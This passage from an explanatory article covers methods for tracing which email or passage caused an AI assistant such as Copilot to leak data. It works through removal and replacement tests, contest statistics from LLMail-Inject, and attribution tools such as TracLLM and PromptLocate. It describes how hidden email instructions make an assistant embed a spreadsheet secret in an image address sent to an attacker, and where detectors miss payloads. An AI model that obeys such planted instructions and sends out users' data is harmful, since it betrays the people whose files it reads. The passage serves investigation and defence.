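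Shapley values can be more misleading when a leak needs one secret from the spreadsheet and any one of three copies of a payload in the email. If Tomas adds the four items in random order, the secret completes the leak unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Its value is therefore three quarters, and the copies split the remaining quarter, so each gets one twelfth. The secret scores nine times as high as any copy, and an investigator who read the scores as blame would start with the company's own spreadsheet. Treating the whole email as one item avoids this distortion and gives the email and the spreadsheet one half each again, so it is better to test whole emails before testing passages within them.

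### Replacing the secret

To find out which item contained the instructions, Tomas can replace the secret instead of removing it. If the spreadsheet in the test account gives a maximum price of 48,210 euros, he can change it to 51,730 and ask Copilot the same question. If the instructions came from the email and the data came from the spreadsheet, Copilot will still produce the image address, now containing the new price.

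He can also change the email. Before running any test, he should replace the attacker's server with one he controls, so that he does not send the attacker more data. Changing the server name again later should change where Copilot sends the price but not the price itself. The complete set of tests would look like this:

| Change in the test account | Expected result if Copilot followed the email and leaked the spreadsheet's price |
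|---|---|
| Cut the hidden text from the email | No image address |
| Remove the spreadsheet | No real price leaks, though an image address may still appear |
| Replace the price in the spreadsheet | Same server name, new price |
| Replace the server name in the email | New server name, same price |

Tomas has to decide in advance what counts as the action. If the action is "Copilot leaks the price", removing the spreadsheet stops it. If the action is "Copilot produces an address on that server", removing the spreadsheet may have no effect, because the model could still produce the address with the price left blank or made up.

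The new price should be a number that appears nowhere else in the account. If Copilot still leaks the old price after the change, it may be reading another file or an outdated index. A replacement test could also have settled the dispute over whether the key in PromptArmor's Slack video was already public. If PromptArmor had changed the key only in the private channel and the new key had appeared in the link, it could only have come from that channel.

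### LLMail-Inject: counting each stage

A leak can fail to happen for several reasons, and a test that records only leaks cannot distinguish them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that recorded each stage of an attack separately. Participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. The assistant's user made a fixed request at each level, such as to summarise recent emails. Participants could not see the assistant's answer, but they learned which stages their email had passed.

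The first phase had about 371,000 submissions, and the assistant retrieved the planted email in 362,000 of them. That share is higher than an attacker could normally expect, because two of the four levels always included the email. The contest also recorded what the assistant did when a filter had detected the attack, which a real product might have blocked:

| Stage reached | Attack not detected | Attack detected |
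|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Message had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Message also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The assistant tried to send a message in 4 per cent of undetected cases and 19 per cent of detected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and making the attack work. In this contest, flagged emails were more likely to have influenced the assistant, but about four in five still did not make it try to send anything. Even a correct injection flag in an audit record is therefore weak evidence that the email caused a particular action.

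The failed submissions make the successful ones more convincing. The assistant received the same request repeatedly and usually sent nothing, so the request itself was not causing the messages. The successful messages also had an address and content that the contest had specified in advance.

At the hardest level, the participants' emails had to make the assistant send a profit forecast that was in another email. The instructions and the data therefore came from separate sources, as in the Slack AI attack. If the organisers changed the forecast for each submission, a participant could not have guessed it and written it into the payload, so a correct figure in the assistant's message would show that the assistant had read it from the other email.

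Tomas also should not test the email in an otherwise empty mailbox, because a payload that fails there could still work in Ines's. In the contest, participants attacking GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models, had the least success at the level with only two emails in the context. Other levels had ten. The planted email's position also differed, so the number of emails may not be the reason.

### TracLLM: searching the context for a cause

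Testing every combination of passages would take far too long, so TracLLM divides the context into groups of passages, estimates each group's Shapley value, and keeps the groups with the highest values. It then splits those groups in half and repeats until only single passages remain.

In the test with five malicious instructions, 94 per cent of the passages TracLLM flagged were malicious, and it found 77 per cent of all the malicious passages. With only one malicious instruction, it found 93 per cent of the malicious passages, but only 24 per cent of those it flagged were malicious, mainly because it always flagged five passages. An investigator would usually get the right passage along with several harmless ones.

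Wang and colleagues also removed the passages that TracLLM identified and ran the model again. With three malicious instructions in each document, the attack's success rate fell from 77 to 3 per cent on one dataset, compared with zero without an attack. In a test with false facts instead of instructions, the rate fell from 68 to 19 per cent, close to the 17 per cent of the time that the model gave the same wrong answer without any attack.

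TracLLM is also useful when an attack depends on two texts. Wang and colleagues hid a phrase in one text, and in another they hid an instruction to output it. TracLLM found 95 per cent of these texts, while the method that tests each passage alone found 14 per cent.

TracLLM took about six to eleven minutes per answer for documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, running on a server with four high-end graphics processors. An ordinary Shapley calculation of similar accuracy took more than 70 minutes per answer on the longest documents.

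Wang and colleagues argue that attackers would find it hard to evade TracLLM, but they support this with a proof instead of testing an attack designed to evade it. The proof covers cases where any one of several texts is enough to cause the output, and cases where all of them are necessary. It does not cover a leak that needs one secret and any one of three payloads. TracLLM should still find all four items, since irrelevant passages would have a Shapley value of zero, but it could rank the secret above the payloads.

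### PromptLocate: finding the payload

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches a suspicious text for a payload without running the assistant again. It splits the text into segments wherever the meaning changes. A small language model trained to recognise injected instructions then checks progressively longer portions of the text to find the segment where the instructions appear. Finally, the program looks for parts of the payload that contain no instructions.

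In tests with seven kinds of attack, the text PromptLocate identified overlapped almost completely with the real payload, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1. On simulated assistants with tools, which are closer to an office assistant, the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Jia and colleagues also designed eight attacks to defeat PromptLocate, and the scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. The program took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor.

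Accurately finding a payload does not show that the model followed it. Jia and colleagues planted three malicious reviews among seven genuine ones for each of 30 products, to make a model's summary describe the product as poor quality. One version of the attack succeeded for only 30 per cent of the products, yet PromptLocate missed just 2 per cent of the planted reviews. Most of the reviews it correctly identified had therefore failed to produce the intended summary. PromptLocate could confirm for Tomas that the trade fair email contains a payload, which he already knows, but not that Copilot followed it.

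PromptLocate would be more useful earlier in an investigation, when someone has 200 emails and no suspect. But Jia and colleagues assume a detector has already flagged the text. If a company ran PromptLocate only on flagged emails, it would never examine one like Aim's, which got past Microsoft's classifiers. An investigator could avoid this by running it on every email in the period, but would get some false alarms.

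False alarms matter because there may be no payload to find, as with Grok Bot. *WebSentinel* (2026) therefore measures how accurately it locates injections in both contaminated and clean web pages.

### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods trace the actions of assistants that use tools. *AgentTracer* (Yao and Lin, 2026) starts from a suspicious action and works backwards through the assistant's earlier actions to find where its behaviour departed from the user's task. Yao and Lin report finding where the injection entered in 94 per cent of cases. An investigator's task is similar, but she may not have a complete record of the assistant's actions.

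*DriftNet* (2026) reports results for 775 attacked runs of such assistants. DriftNet found the exact entry point 94.9 per cent of the time even in the hardest cases, where the assistant acted on the payload only after some harmless steps. Most misses occurred because it failed to detect the attack at all.

*CausalArmor* (2026) describes a system that uses removal tests to stop attacks before they succeed. When an assistant is about to take a sensitive action, the system measures how much the action depends on the user's request and on each piece of outside text. If the action depends more on an outside text than on the request, the system cleans that text before continuing. Like *AttriGuard*, CausalArmor judges a text by its effects. But it removes one item at a time, so if a payload appears in several copies, removing one could in principle leave the action unchanged, and the test would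 miss that copy's influence.

These accuracy figures come from attacks whose sources the researchers already knew. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) warns that tracing can become less accurate when attackers paraphrase their text or when malicious and harmless documents jointly produce an answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) tests a tracing method against attackers who know exactly how it works, which is a harder test than most. The only evidence for AgentSense, a Cato product, is the vendor's claim, with no measurements to compare with these results.

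*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) lets an investigator specify what to trace. It separates the origin of the values used in an action from the origin of unsafe behaviour. In Tomas's case, the values would trace to the spreadsheet and the unsafe behaviour to the email.

### What an outsider can test

Most of these methods need information that a Copilot customer does not have. TracLLM needs every passage in the context and the ability to run the model on selected passages. In its standard form, it also needs the probability the model assigns to an answer, although Wang and colleagues got similar accuracy on GPT-4o-mini by comparing the wording of its answers instead. A later paper from the same group, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), reports a faster and more accurate method that uses the model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate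 how strongly it connects different parts of the text. Microsoft could give its own investigators that access, but outside researchers studying Copilot have had to infer even what the context contained.

Tomas can run PromptLocate on the email because he has its full text and the program doesn't need Copilot's model. He can also run the removal and replacement tests through the ordinary Copilot interface, but he needs the email, a test account, and the original wording of Ines's question, which the company did not save.

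Even a clear result would show only how Copilot behaves now, and Microsoft may have changed the model or added a filter since 9 September. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried attacks from their contest on other models, 58 per cent worked on GPT-4o but only 22.8 per cent on the newer GPT-5. If the price leaks in Tomas's test only when the email is present, he will have good evidence that the email could have caused the original leak. If the price doesn't leak either way, the email may still have been the source.
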